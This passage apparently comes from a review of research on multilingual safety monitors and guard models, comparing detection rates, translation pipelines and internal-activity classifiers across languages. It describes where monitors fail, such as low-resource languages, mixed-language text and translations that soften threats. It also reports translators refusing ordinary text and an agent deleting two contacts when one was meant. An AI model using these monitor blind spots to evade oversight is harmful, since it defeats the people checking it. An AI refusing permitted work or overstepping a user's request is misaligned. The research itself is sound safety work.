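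Some of these figures are uncertain. The Nyanja test has only 39 conversations and the Luganda test 74, so the Nyanja error rate could easily be off by eight points. The Ewe test has 345, but its translations may be poor. The researchers filtered translations using scores from a GPT model, and native speakers checked samples only in Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The Ewe translations received some of the highest scores. If the scoring model reads Ewe poorly, as the monitors seem to, those scores are weak evidence of quality, and some of the 41% may come from translation errors that nobody caught.

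Eleven of the fifteen monitors scored higher when the researchers translated only the conversations and left the rules in English than when they translated both. Poor translation of the rules may explain this. Before filtering, the Igbo rules averaged 43 out of 100 for translation quality, compared with 92 for the Igbo conversations. Whatever the cause, a developer whose monitor works best in English has no obvious reason to translate its rules, and these results are some evidence against doing so.

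### Small guards, plain requests and subtle violations

Even a tiny guard model can do well on familiar material. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard models, gives a detection rate of about 90% and a false alarm rate of 4.3% for a 0.8-billion-parameter model, which outscored open guards more than 30 times its size. A 4-billion-parameter version mainly reduced false alarms, to 3.5%. These figures are averages over seven sets of user requests, mostly in English, so they don't show how accurate the guards are in any other language, even though the training data covered 46 languages. The guards also classify only what users ask, whereas a monitor has to read what a model writes or does.

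Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BABELSAFE* from less familiar material, a set of 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 countries and regions. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and models then wrote the test items directly in that language. The benchmark covers Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, with Canadian French as a separate thirteenth setting.

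The table gives the results of 11 existing guards on two kinds of item, averaged over all the languages. "Requests" are direct questions from users. "Responses" are answers from a model, which the researchers placed close to the line between following and breaking a rule.

| Guard model | Requests: detection rate | Requests: false alarm rate | Responses: detection rate | Responses: false alarm rate |
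|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 44% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 24% | 17% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 59% | 16% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 48% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 35% | 19% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
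| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 1B seems to flag more bad responses than any other guard, but it flags harmless ones just as often, so its verdicts don't help tell the two apart. Most of the other guards miss nearly every bad response.

Many of the rules come from regional regulation and fall outside the general categories of harm that most guards learn, so it would be a mistake to blame these figures on language. Of the 11 guards, only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule along with each item, which must account for some of its lead. Zhao and colleagues also trained their own guard, BabelGuard-7B, which detected 49% of bad responses with the rule and 38% without it.

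BabelGuard-7B is also the only guard for which they report results by language, and the differences are small. On requests, its F1 ranged from 95 in German, Korean and Spanish to 99 in French. On responses, it ranged from 62 in German to 68 in French and Spanish, with English at 66. F1 varied by at most six points between languages but was about 30 points lower on responses than on requests in every language. A guard trained on thousands of items in these languages should perform fairly evenly across them, and all 12 have ample training text. The result is still encouraging for developers whose users write in major languages, since it suggests that a guard can be about equally accurate in all of them.

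Detection within each language depended heavily on the kind of item, which is less encouraging for the assured rate. BabelGuard-7B detected 99% of bad requests but only 49% of bad responses. A developer who tested only requests would greatly overestimate the detection of bad responses, in English as much as in Korean.

Some of the missed responses may not be violations. Five AI models labelled the items, and Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four agreed. When native speakers judged samples, they agreed with the labels 88% of the time for requests but only 73% for responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* similarly attributes most of its guard's apparent misses on other test sets to wrong labels.

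Zhao and colleagues also ran the 11 guards on older benchmarks, including PolyGuardPrompts, which has about 29,000 items in 17 languages. All 11 scored lower on responses than on requests there too. PolyGuard-Qwen, from the makers of that benchmark, had the highest F1 on requests (89) but only 57 on responses, where gpt-oss-safeguard led with 75. F1 falls automatically when harmful items are rarer, so the mix of items may explain part of the gap. Even so, developers monitoring a model's output should look at the scores for responses, which are usually lower.

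Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, and this reduces some guards' accuracy more than others'. On two collections of 315 harmful requests, one with each request in a single language and the other with languages mixed, F1 fell from 80 to 63 for gpt-oss-safeguard and from 77 to 56 for Qwen3Guard 8B, but rose from 78 to 81 for PolyGuard-Qwen. A guard's results in two separate languages therefore do not reliably predict its accuracy on text that mixes them.

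### AI judges compared with human readers

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of an AI judge with human readers across languages. Government AI institutes in Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages and gave them, along with the English originals, to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model, which the organisers chose as a compromise between cost and performance, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then judged the same answers. The institutes published the results in January 2026 but ran the tests around the beginning of 2025, so the error rates are for models that are now old.

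Vij and colleagues found that the judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases. The rate was 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It was 5% or less in each of the other four languages (English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili).

The order is odd because Japanese has far more training text than Swahili, and French has more than Malay. One explanation is that the rate appears to combine disagreements about harm with disagreements about refusals. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and most of their disagreements were about what counted as a refusal. The models often avoided saying no outright in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal sounds rude. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer.

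Another explanation is that the models often answered in a different language from the prompt. In one set of Japanese tests, 62% of the answers were in English. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. The judge seldom had to read Cantonese, so the low disagreement in Cantonese is weak evidence of how well it reads the language.

The Japanese team published full counts for one set of 400 prompts, so a detection rate can be calculated. Annotators found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge had flagged 41 of them. For the second model, the judge had flagged 11 of 30. Its overall detection rate was therefore 47%, with no false alarms on the 689 acceptable answers. The judge still agreed with the annotators on 93% of all 800 answers, because most of the answers were acceptable. The 97% agreement in French could also hide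 a lower detection rate. If 10% of answers are unacceptable and the judge misses 30% of those but raises no false alarms, agreement is still 97%.

The absence of false alarms may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the Japanese annotators could see its verdict while forming their own, which may have made them readier to accept its alarms. The team recommends hiding the verdict in future. Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer changed their verdict on a second reading.

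Across the exercise, the judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named person could be used for a DNA test. The answer listed practical requirements and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted it because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the test. The judge made the same error of judgement in English, so translating the answer would not have helped.

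Other mistakes look more like failures to understand the language. The judge classified a Swahili answer beginning *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal. The Kenyan annotators also saw it reject harmless Swahili answers, so its Swahili errors ran in both directions. In Farsi, it rejected a harmless ballad about a gunslinger named Perto, saying it endorsed illegal weapons, but accepted the English version, whose hero was named Caleb. The name may have influenced the judge, though one example can't establish that.

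A newer judge did much better on a narrower task. In the phone benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checks whether an agent's messages contain what they should. Caciolai and colleagues translated 153 records of agents' work that people had already judged into the ten languages and had the model assess every version. A faithful translation shouldn't change whether the work was good, so any change in the verdict points to a problem with the judge or the translation.

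Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.97 in English and Mandarin, 0.96 in Japanese and 0.89 in Turkish, the lowest. The judge was also slightly stricter outside English. It accepted 102 of the 153 records in English and fewer in all ten other languages, down to 95 in Hindi. People had accepted 100. In a monitor, this extra strictness would mean a few more false alarms for Hindi speakers.

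Three linguists looked more closely at 16 tasks and found that the judge was inconsistent, as well as stricter in some languages than in others. It rejected a Spanish message for misspelling the name Dupont, although the agent had spelled it correctly. In Japanese, it rejected two messages that left out a currency unit but accepted a third that left out the same unit. Sixteen tasks are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

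The judge that almost matched human verdicts in Japanese may have done better than the one that missed half the harm for several reasons. It is newer, and it had a reference answer to compare against, which is an easier task than deciding whether something is harmful. A monitor in use seldom has a reference answer, so its accuracy is probably closer to that of the weaker judge than the kappa figures suggest, even if it reads as well as the stronger one.

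### Local harms, agent actions and the choice of language

A benchmark translated from English keeps English-speaking countries' ideas of harm. One prompt in the government exercise tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotator for Cantonese applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016 and could no longer be infringed. Translated tests also omit harms that exist only locally, so they don't measure whether a monitor catches them.

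Even where the harm carries over in translation, the language may be unnatural. The Farsi prompts were formal, although native speakers often chat in a substantially different informal variety. *BABELSAFE* avoids translation and *UbuntuGuard* starts from local questions, but models wrote most of the text in both, so neither shows how well a monitor handles the way people ordinarily write.

Nearly all of these tests leave out the commands, code and error messages in an agent's working record. Including them could make a language gap smaller or larger. A monitor that sees the commands may need little Swahili, but finding one suspicious Swahili sentence in hours of logs is harder than any task in these benchmarks. The phone benchmark does involve actions, but its judge assesses whether the agent completed the task, not whether it caused harm.

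That benchmark nevertheless includes a case in which an agent did more damage in some languages than in others. A user with two American contacts asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US". The English singular shows that the user has one person in mind, and in all three English attempts Claude asked which one. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages Claude deleted both contacts in all three attempts. A monitor with perfect Japanese might well have allowed the deletion, because the Japanese request doesn't specify whether the user meant one contact or two. This is at least one way that harm could be more common in some languages than in others, even if the monitor read every language equally well.

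In all of these studies, the researchers chose the language of each item, and none measured a monitor's accuracy when the monitored model chose its own language. The government exercise came close by accident, since its models often answered in English or Mandarin when the prompt was in another language. However, the institutes reported the judge's errors by the language of the prompt, and sorting the same verdicts by the language of the answer would be an easy way to learn more. The published results offer even less to a developer who wants an assured rate. *UbuntuGuard* gives overall error rates by language and *BABELSAFE* gives F1 by language for one guard, but neither figure separates missed harm from false alarms. The Japanese team's counts do separate them and give a detection rate of 47% in one of the world's best-resourced languages.

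## Experiments that widen the monitor's languages

A developer whose monitor reads Swahili badly can train it on more languages. Labelled examples of harm are scarce in most languages, so researchers rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in some languages improves performance in others. Transfer works because a multilingual model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar representations in any language. If *nimefuta faili zote* and "I have deleted all the files" have nearly the same representation, a classifier trained on English examples to flag such messages will probably flag the Swahili one too.

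### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They started with XLM-R, a small model that had already learned from ordinary text in all 100, and turned it into a guard model in four steps:

1. They machine-translated a set of harmful requests into every language and averaged XLM-R's representations of the sentences in each one, which gave a single list of numbers per language.
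2. A standard clustering program sorted the languages into eight groups by these averages. One group contains Hindi, Tamil and 14 other South Asian languages, and another contains Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and four more African languages.
3. They chose one or two relatively well-resourced languages from each group and translated about 30,000 labelled English items into them. Swahili represents the African group.
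4. They trained XLM-R on all 13 versions to label text as safe or unsafe, then tested it on 11 low-resource languages that were not among the 13.

The larger version of the guard has 0.56 billion parameters. Its F1, averaged over six test sets, was 86.3 in English and 84.8 across the 11 new languages. Icelandic was lowest at 82.6, followed by Pashto and Hausa. Bansal and Mishra attribute the Icelandic result to the language's complex word forms, which XLM-R breaks into many fragments. A version of the guard half the size did worse, with 83.7 in English and 77.7 in Thai, its weakest language.

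The tests overstate how well the guard transfers to new languages, because four of the six sets contain only harmful items and a guard that flagged everything would score 100. On those four, the larger version averaged 88.7 in English and 88.4 in the new languages. On the two sets that also contain harmless items, it averaged 81.7 in English and 77.5 in the new languages, with Thai lowest at 74.2. The guard apparently still catches plain harm in a new language but has more trouble telling harmful text from harmless text.

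All the test items in the new languages are also machine translations. On a separate set of questions about harms specific to local cultures, the larger version had an F1 of only 56.8. Every question in that set is harmful, so this score means the model detected about 40% of them.

Training a guard on a major related language can work as well as training it on the target language. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. Across 15 languages in the South Asian group, the Hindi guard averaged 85.6 and the Sindhi guard 78.0.

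It is less clear how much the grouping helps. In six languages from the Hindi group, a guard trained on Hindi scored 3.6 points higher than one trained on Chinese, but in six languages from the Chinese group, the Chinese guard scored only 0.8 points higher. A guard trained on both languages outperformed both single-language guards in each group. A comparison with 13 languages chosen at random would show whether the groups matter or variety alone is enough.

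### Adapting the examples before translating them

Translated training data reflects English-speaking countries' ideas of harm, just as translated benchmarks do. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this, starting from the same English dataset that Bansal and Mishra used. One language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for each target culture, changing names, food, festivals and idioms. Four models labelled the new versions, and the researchers kept only those whose majority label matched the original label. Google Translate then translated the text into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai.

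The quality check didn't require anyone who could read those languages. Software translated each item back into English and discarded it if an English guard labeled it differently from the original. A language model also rated the translations, and the researchers dropped the worst. They then added some synthetic adversarial examples, which brought the dataset to 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English, and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B.

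The table compares the result with that of an earlier guard, which NVIDIA built on the same kind of model using only English data. The numbers are F1 scores on requests from the researchers' own test set.

| Language | English-only guard | CultureGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| Spanish | 69.2 | 84.9 |
| Hindi | 59.0 | 84.1 |
| Thai | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Arabic | 56.5 | 84.8 |
| Japanese | 50.0 | 85.4 |

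Nearly all of the gain came from training on more languages. Across eight test sets, the English-only guard averaged 64.2, a guard trained on plain translations averaged 81.7, and one trained on culturally adapted translations averaged 82.8.

Joshi and colleagues measured transfer by training guards on different numbers of languages and testing each on the same 17. Average F1 on requests was 79.1 for the guard trained on only English and Hindi. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, and adding eight more languages raised it only to 85.3. A guard therefore seems to need training in only a few varied languages to handle others that have plenty of text.

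The untrained languages in that test, such as Italian, Korean, Dutch and Finnish, all have plenty of text. On UbuntuGuard's African-language conversations, CultureGuard did no better than flagging everything. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to smaller languages within one region. Its guard, trained on ten major South Asian languages plus English, had F1 scores ranging from 75 in Konkani to 84 in Nepali on six other languages. Detection of harm that depends on local culture transferred worst.

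CultureGuard also performed unevenly across the languages it was trained on. On a set of toxic texts, its F1 was 96 in English, 89 in Arabic and 84 in Thai. On XSafety, another outside test, its detection rate was 81% in English but only 47–50% in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Japanese. Poor reading ability probably doesn't explain the XSafety gap, because detection was no better in French and German than in Hindi. The translated items may be harder to judge or have less reliable labels. PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard trained on 17 languages, showed the same drop.

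### Classifying the model's internal activity

A monitor can examine the monitored model's internal representations of a text instead of reading the text itself. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier in *OMNIGUARD*. A language model processes text in layers, each with its own representation of the text, and the researchers looked for the layer where the representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar.

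They measured likeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each layer gets a "U-Score":

U-Score = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

The subtraction is needed because some layers represent all sentences similarly. If translations had an average similarity of 0.9 in a layer but unrelated sentences averaged 0.85, the U-Score would be only 0.05, and similarity in that layer would be a poor measure of shared meaning. Verma and colleagues calculated the score for Llama 3.3 70B, using translated sentences in 53 natural languages and 20 artificial encodings of text. For natural languages, it peaked at layer 57 of 81.

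They then trained a small classifier on layer 57's representations of 2,800 requests in about half of the languages and encodings. Half of the requests were harmful. On four tests of toxic text, the classifier was right 73% of the time with layer 57 and 59–68% with three other layers.

This approach largely removes the gap in language skill, because the classifier uses the monitored model's understanding of the text. It also adds almost no delay, since the model already reads the text, and it ran about 120 times faster than the fastest guard in the comparison. But the developer needs access to the model's internal activity. A company has that access for its own models, and anyone can get it for an open model, but an outside customer of a closed model can't. The classifier also depends on how well the model reads, so it tends to be less accurate in languages that Llama handles poorly.

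OmniGuard was more accurate than PolyGuard in low-resource languages (86% to 79%) and on the artificial encodings (73% to 21%), but less accurate in high-resource languages (88% to 94%).

These averages have the same weakness as the CREST scores. Nine of the 13 test sets contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flags readily scores well on them. On each of the four that also contain harmless text, PolyGuard beat OmniGuard by 1.5 to 3 points. OmniGuard's accuracy on those four was 69–77%, compared with about 50% for guessing. All 13 sets test only requests, so they don't measure how well the classifier would detect harm in what a model writes or does.

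### Recognising harm without refusing

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) reported results that seem to contradict all this. The researchers studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and rewrote the requests as people in their communities would phrase them.

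Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in its representations. To locate it, the researchers subtracted the average representation of harmless English requests from that of harmful ones. Call the result e, and call the same difference in Hausa h. The share of the English signal that survives in Hausa is

retained share = (h · e) / (e · e) × 100%

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The share is 100% if h equals e and zero if the two are at right angles. For the direct translations, the share was between −7% and 9% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. The models also rarely refused, giving standard refusal phrases a probability of about 1% on average.

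Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode harmful concepts in these languages but don't connect them to safety behaviour. Their main evidence that the models encode the concepts is a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between the translated and rewritten requests. But both versions are in the same language, and a model could represent two Hausa sentences similarly because they share most of their words, even if it encodes the meaning of neither. The calculation also subtracts the same harmless Hausa text from both versions, which raises the similarity further.

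The answers suggest that the models' failure to understand explains at least part of the result. Native speakers found much repetition in them and, in Amharic, strings that are not words. In one Swahili example, Mistral appeared to agree to help sell stolen goods. According to the paper's main text, the model clearly understood the request, but according to the comment printed with the example, its understanding was limited. The harmless texts also came from different datasets in different languages, so some of the mismatch may reflect subject matter or style. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and may not apply to larger models.

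Even if Oppong and colleagues are right, their conclusion doesn't contradict OmniGuard. They asked whether harmful requests in Hausa activate a model's English refusal signal, whereas OmniGuard trains a new classifier to find any signal of harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, cite earlier work showing that the two signals are separate, so a model can recognise a request as harmful, which is all a monitor needs, and still comply.

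*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models still mostly recognize harm in low-resource languages. In tests across 23 languages, a harm signal learned from high-resource languages worked almost as well in low-resource ones, although the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%.

Balani and Panda show that this depends on which harmless requests a test includes. They trained a simple classifier on a model's representations of English requests and applied it to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless requests were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. In the hard test, they were requests that sounded harmful, such as a question about killing a computer process. The table shows, for Qwen 2.5 7B, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless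 one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. Bad translation can't be the whole explanation. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, yet the score fell by 0.21 between the two tests in Telugu and by only 0.02 in Vietnamese. Balani and Panda suspect that the way models split words into pieces also contributes. Qwen needed about eight pieces in Telugu for each English word, but with only nine languages they couldn't separate this effect from the general shortage of text.

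These results fit the CREST and OmniGuard scores, which were also lower on tests that included harmless items. The ability to recognise that a text is about something dangerous seems to transfer well to low-resource languages, but the ability to tell an attack from a routine clean-up seems to transfer poorly. OmniGuard might do better than Balani and Panda's classifier on the hard test, since it uses a much larger model and trains on many languages, but its published results don't include that test in Amharic or Swahili.

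Training can also improve a model's own behaviour across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training in 43 languages made models safer in 16 others. For Llama 3.1, the average rate of harmful answers in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili fell from 4.3% to 1.6%. But the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model judged the answers, and it did badly on UbuntuGuard's African-language items, so the Swahili part of that figure is somewhat doubtful.

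### What a wider monitor costs

Training data is now fairly easy to produce. All of these projects relied heavily on machine translation, and Bramhecha and colleagues trained IndicGuard on two modest graphics processors with about 25,000 examples per language. PolyGuard used 1.91 million examples, while OmniGuard needed about 100,000, counting every translation. People who can check the data in each language are harder to find, and the CultureGuard method was designed to work without them.

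Adding languages to a model of fixed size could reduce its accuracy in English, because the languages have to share its capacity, but the measured loss is small. NVIDIA's guard trained on plain translations was within 1.6 points of the English-only guard on all eight English tests, and slightly better on half of them. The larger CREST guard averaged 86.4 on six English tests, against 86.9 for an English-only guard of similar size.

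Establishing trust in the new monitor probably takes the most work. A monitor usually flags anything that scores above a threshold, and a threshold that suits English may not suit other languages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives an example from models that make decisions only when they are confident enough. The researchers set a threshold on 1,000 American English items so that 95% of accepted decisions would be right. One model met that target in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region. Its accuracy in English was about one percentage point above the target, and in most other languages accuracy dropped by more than that.

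A few examples can help reset a threshold, and they don't always have to be in the target language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures*, harm classifiers for Google's Gemma that were given examples in one low-resource language averaged an F1 of 91 both in that language and in others. For Llama, the average was 80 in the same language but 63 in others, so a developer can't count on examples in one language working for another.

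Training can also teach a guard to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes multilingual training data built so that non-Latin writing alone doesn't raise the unsafe score. A developer should therefore test for false alarms on harmless text in each language, including text that sounds harmful.

Classifiers that read a model's internal activity need new tests when the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on a base model ranked requests about as well on two later versions of it. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and the classifiers flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful in an independent set.

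Developers need to do this work even for languages listed in a guard's documentation, because some multilingual guards in UbuntuGuard missed most violations even in English. If a guard's true detection rate is 80%, a developer needs about 180 harmful items to get an estimate that is typically within three percentage points. Covering 100 languages would take about 18,000 harmful items, plus harmless ones that resemble them, and people who know each language would have to check them all.

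Retraining can also weaken the case for using a trusted model. A developer may trust a small model because of how it was trained. Adding hundreds of thousands of training examples that other models rewrote and labelled changes the basis for that trust, so the developer has to repeat the safety checks as well as the language tests. Translating the text instead would leave the monitor unchanged, but the translator would need its own tests.

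## Experiments that translate text before judging it

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a monitor can put a translation layer in front of it. Software detects the language of each message, sends English text straight to the monitor and translates everything else into English first. The system should also store the original so that someone who knows the language can check flagged messages against it. A monitor that sees only the translation can't recover anything the translator dropped.

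In published tests, translating text before judging it usually helped small classifiers that had little training in the original language, but it made large multilingual models worse at judging memes.

### Toxic comments in 17 languages

Researchers at Meta ran the broadest of these tests in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). They gathered ten collections of online posts and comments in 17 languages, with human labels for toxic or hateful text. They compared 27 pipelines, which judged the text either in its original language or after translation into English. The pipelines used five translation systems and nine judges, of which eight were small classifiers and one was a general language model.

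The main measure was AUC, short for "area under the curve". A classifier gives each text a score, and a developer flags everything above a threshold. As the threshold falls, the detection rate and the false alarm rate both rise. AUC is the area under the curve that plots one against the other:

AUC = ∫ (detection rate) d(false alarm rate)

Balani and Panda used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in their easy and hard tests. AUC is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The toxic text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC lets researchers compare pipelines without choosing a threshold, although a monitor in use still needs one.

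For each language, the researchers compared the best pipeline that translated the text first with the best classifier that read the original. Some of these classifiers had trained on data like the test set, such as Russian comments from the same collection. Others had trained on different material, which is more common in practice. The table shows the AUC for ten of the languages, starting with those that have the most text on the web.

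| Language | Original text, classifier trained on similar data | Original text, classifier trained on other data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
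| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |

Translation beat the classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, with a margin of about 0.2 in Turkish and Ukrainian. It also beat the classifiers trained on similar data in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish).

The figure of 13 somewhat overstates the advantage of translation. In four of those languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both pipelines did worse than guessing, so neither would be usable. The researchers also picked the best result in each language after testing, and they had far more combinations of translator and English classifier to pick from than classifiers for the original text. When they used the same multilingual classifier in both pipelines and varied only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

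Translation helped more when the translations were better and when the language had more web text. The researchers measured this using one English classifier for all the translations and one multilingual classifier for all the originals. If the pattern is general, translation helps least in the languages the monitor handles worst, and *Translate, then Detect* acknowledges that translation could widen the gap between languages. This is plausible because a shortage of text in a language weakens translation as well as monitoring.

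The evidence from low-resource languages is shaky, though. The seven languages with the least web text are Amharic, Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Hebrew and Hindi. In all of them except Amharic, even the best translated pipeline scored below 0.5. The data for five of those six languages come from a single collection of comments in Indian languages, so the low scores may reflect problems with the collection or its labels. Amharic, which has the least web text of the seven, had the highest score for translated text, 0.99.

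The results for the general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest the opposite. Across all the languages, it judged translations only slightly more accurately than originals, but it did better with translations in six of the seven low-resource ones. A poor translation may still help if the monitor can barely read the original. In six of those seven languages, the small English classifier judged translations more accurately than Llama did, so replacing an English-only classifier with a general model may not improve accuracy.

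### Translators that decline

A general language model can translate well, but its safety training may lead it to treat a request to translate a threat as harmful and decline. The monitor then receives an apology, or nothing, instead of the translated threat. An apology looks harmless, so a badly designed system would let the original message pass.

Language models occasionally refuse to translate even ordinary text. *MultiSlav* (2025), a paper on translation for Slavic languages, reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations in a standard test set (0.55%) and PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). All of them touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or killing. The target language also mattered, as a sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered a content filter when the target was Czech. These are old models, but refusal remains hard to predict. *Understanding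 LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that nine language models differed widely in how readily they translated harmful text.

The Meta team tried to fix the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B further on translation examples. Refusals fell in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of the texts that the original model appeared to have refused, in five languages, and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of text, such as German, but detection got worse in some low-resource languages. A developer who applied this fix everywhere would therefore weaken the monitor in some languages it already handled badly.

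A simpler safeguard is to treat a translator's refusal as a warning. The system can hold the message and send the original to a second translator or to a person. This catches only outright refusals, not translations that soften a threat.

### How much a weak translator costs

For *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) trained their own translator on harmful text because they suspected that existing translators had been trained on little of it. They started with mBART-50, a model that translates about 50 languages into English, and extended it to 132 languages with machine-translated examples. A 3-billion-parameter guard model then reads the English translation, writes a short assessment and labels the text safe or unsafe.

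A model without safety training wrote 500 English texts for the test set, and Google's translation service translated them into each of the other languages. A panel of AI models supplied the labels. Because the content is the same in every language and the same guard reads all of it in English, the difference between the English results and the rest fairly directly measures how much translation reduces the guard's accuracy. The guard detected 96% of unsafe texts and flagged 1% of safe ones when the texts were originally in English. For texts in the other languages, it detected 65% of unsafe texts and flagged 23% of safe ones.

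The theoretical example assumed that translation would raise Swahili detection to 70%, which is close to X-Guard's 65%. But the example left out false alarms, and a monitor that interrupts almost a quarter of harmless work would be hard to tolerate. The 65% is also an average, so the assured rate must be lower.

Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. On a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, their translator averaged 39.7 in languages that mBART-50 already supported and 19.1 in those they had added. The guard can't have contributed much to the low scores, given its results in English.

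They also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, which read the text without translation. The table gives the accuracy of both, starting with the language in which Llama Guard did worst.

| Language | Llama Guard 3 8B, original text | X-Guard, translated text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.8% | 85.0% | +12.2 |
| Thai | 75.0% | 81.0% | +6.0 |
| German | 79.0% | 82.8% | +3.8 |
| Portuguese | 80.2% | 81.6% | +1.4 |
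| Italian | 80.4% | 73.1% | −7.3 |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 70.8% | −9.8 |
| French | 87.2% | 70.4% | −16.8 |

X-Guard gained less from translating languages that Llama Guard handled better. Seven languages are too few to establish a rule, and the guards differ in ways other than translation (in English, X-Guard scored 97.2% and Llama Guard 92.4%). The low French and Spanish scores reflect this translator more than translation in general, since many systems translate both languages into English well.

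Real messages would probably be harder for X-Guard than the test was, because its translator was trained on Google's translations and the test consisted of them too. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that it struggles with slang, idioms and harm specific to a culture.

### Memes that lose their meaning

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, found that translating captions made models worse at detecting hateful memes. They tested seven general models that handle images and text, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, on hateful and harmless memes from Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish sources. They used Google Translate to translate each caption into the other five languages but left the picture, including any words inside it, unchanged. All the models had their highest F1 with the original captions.

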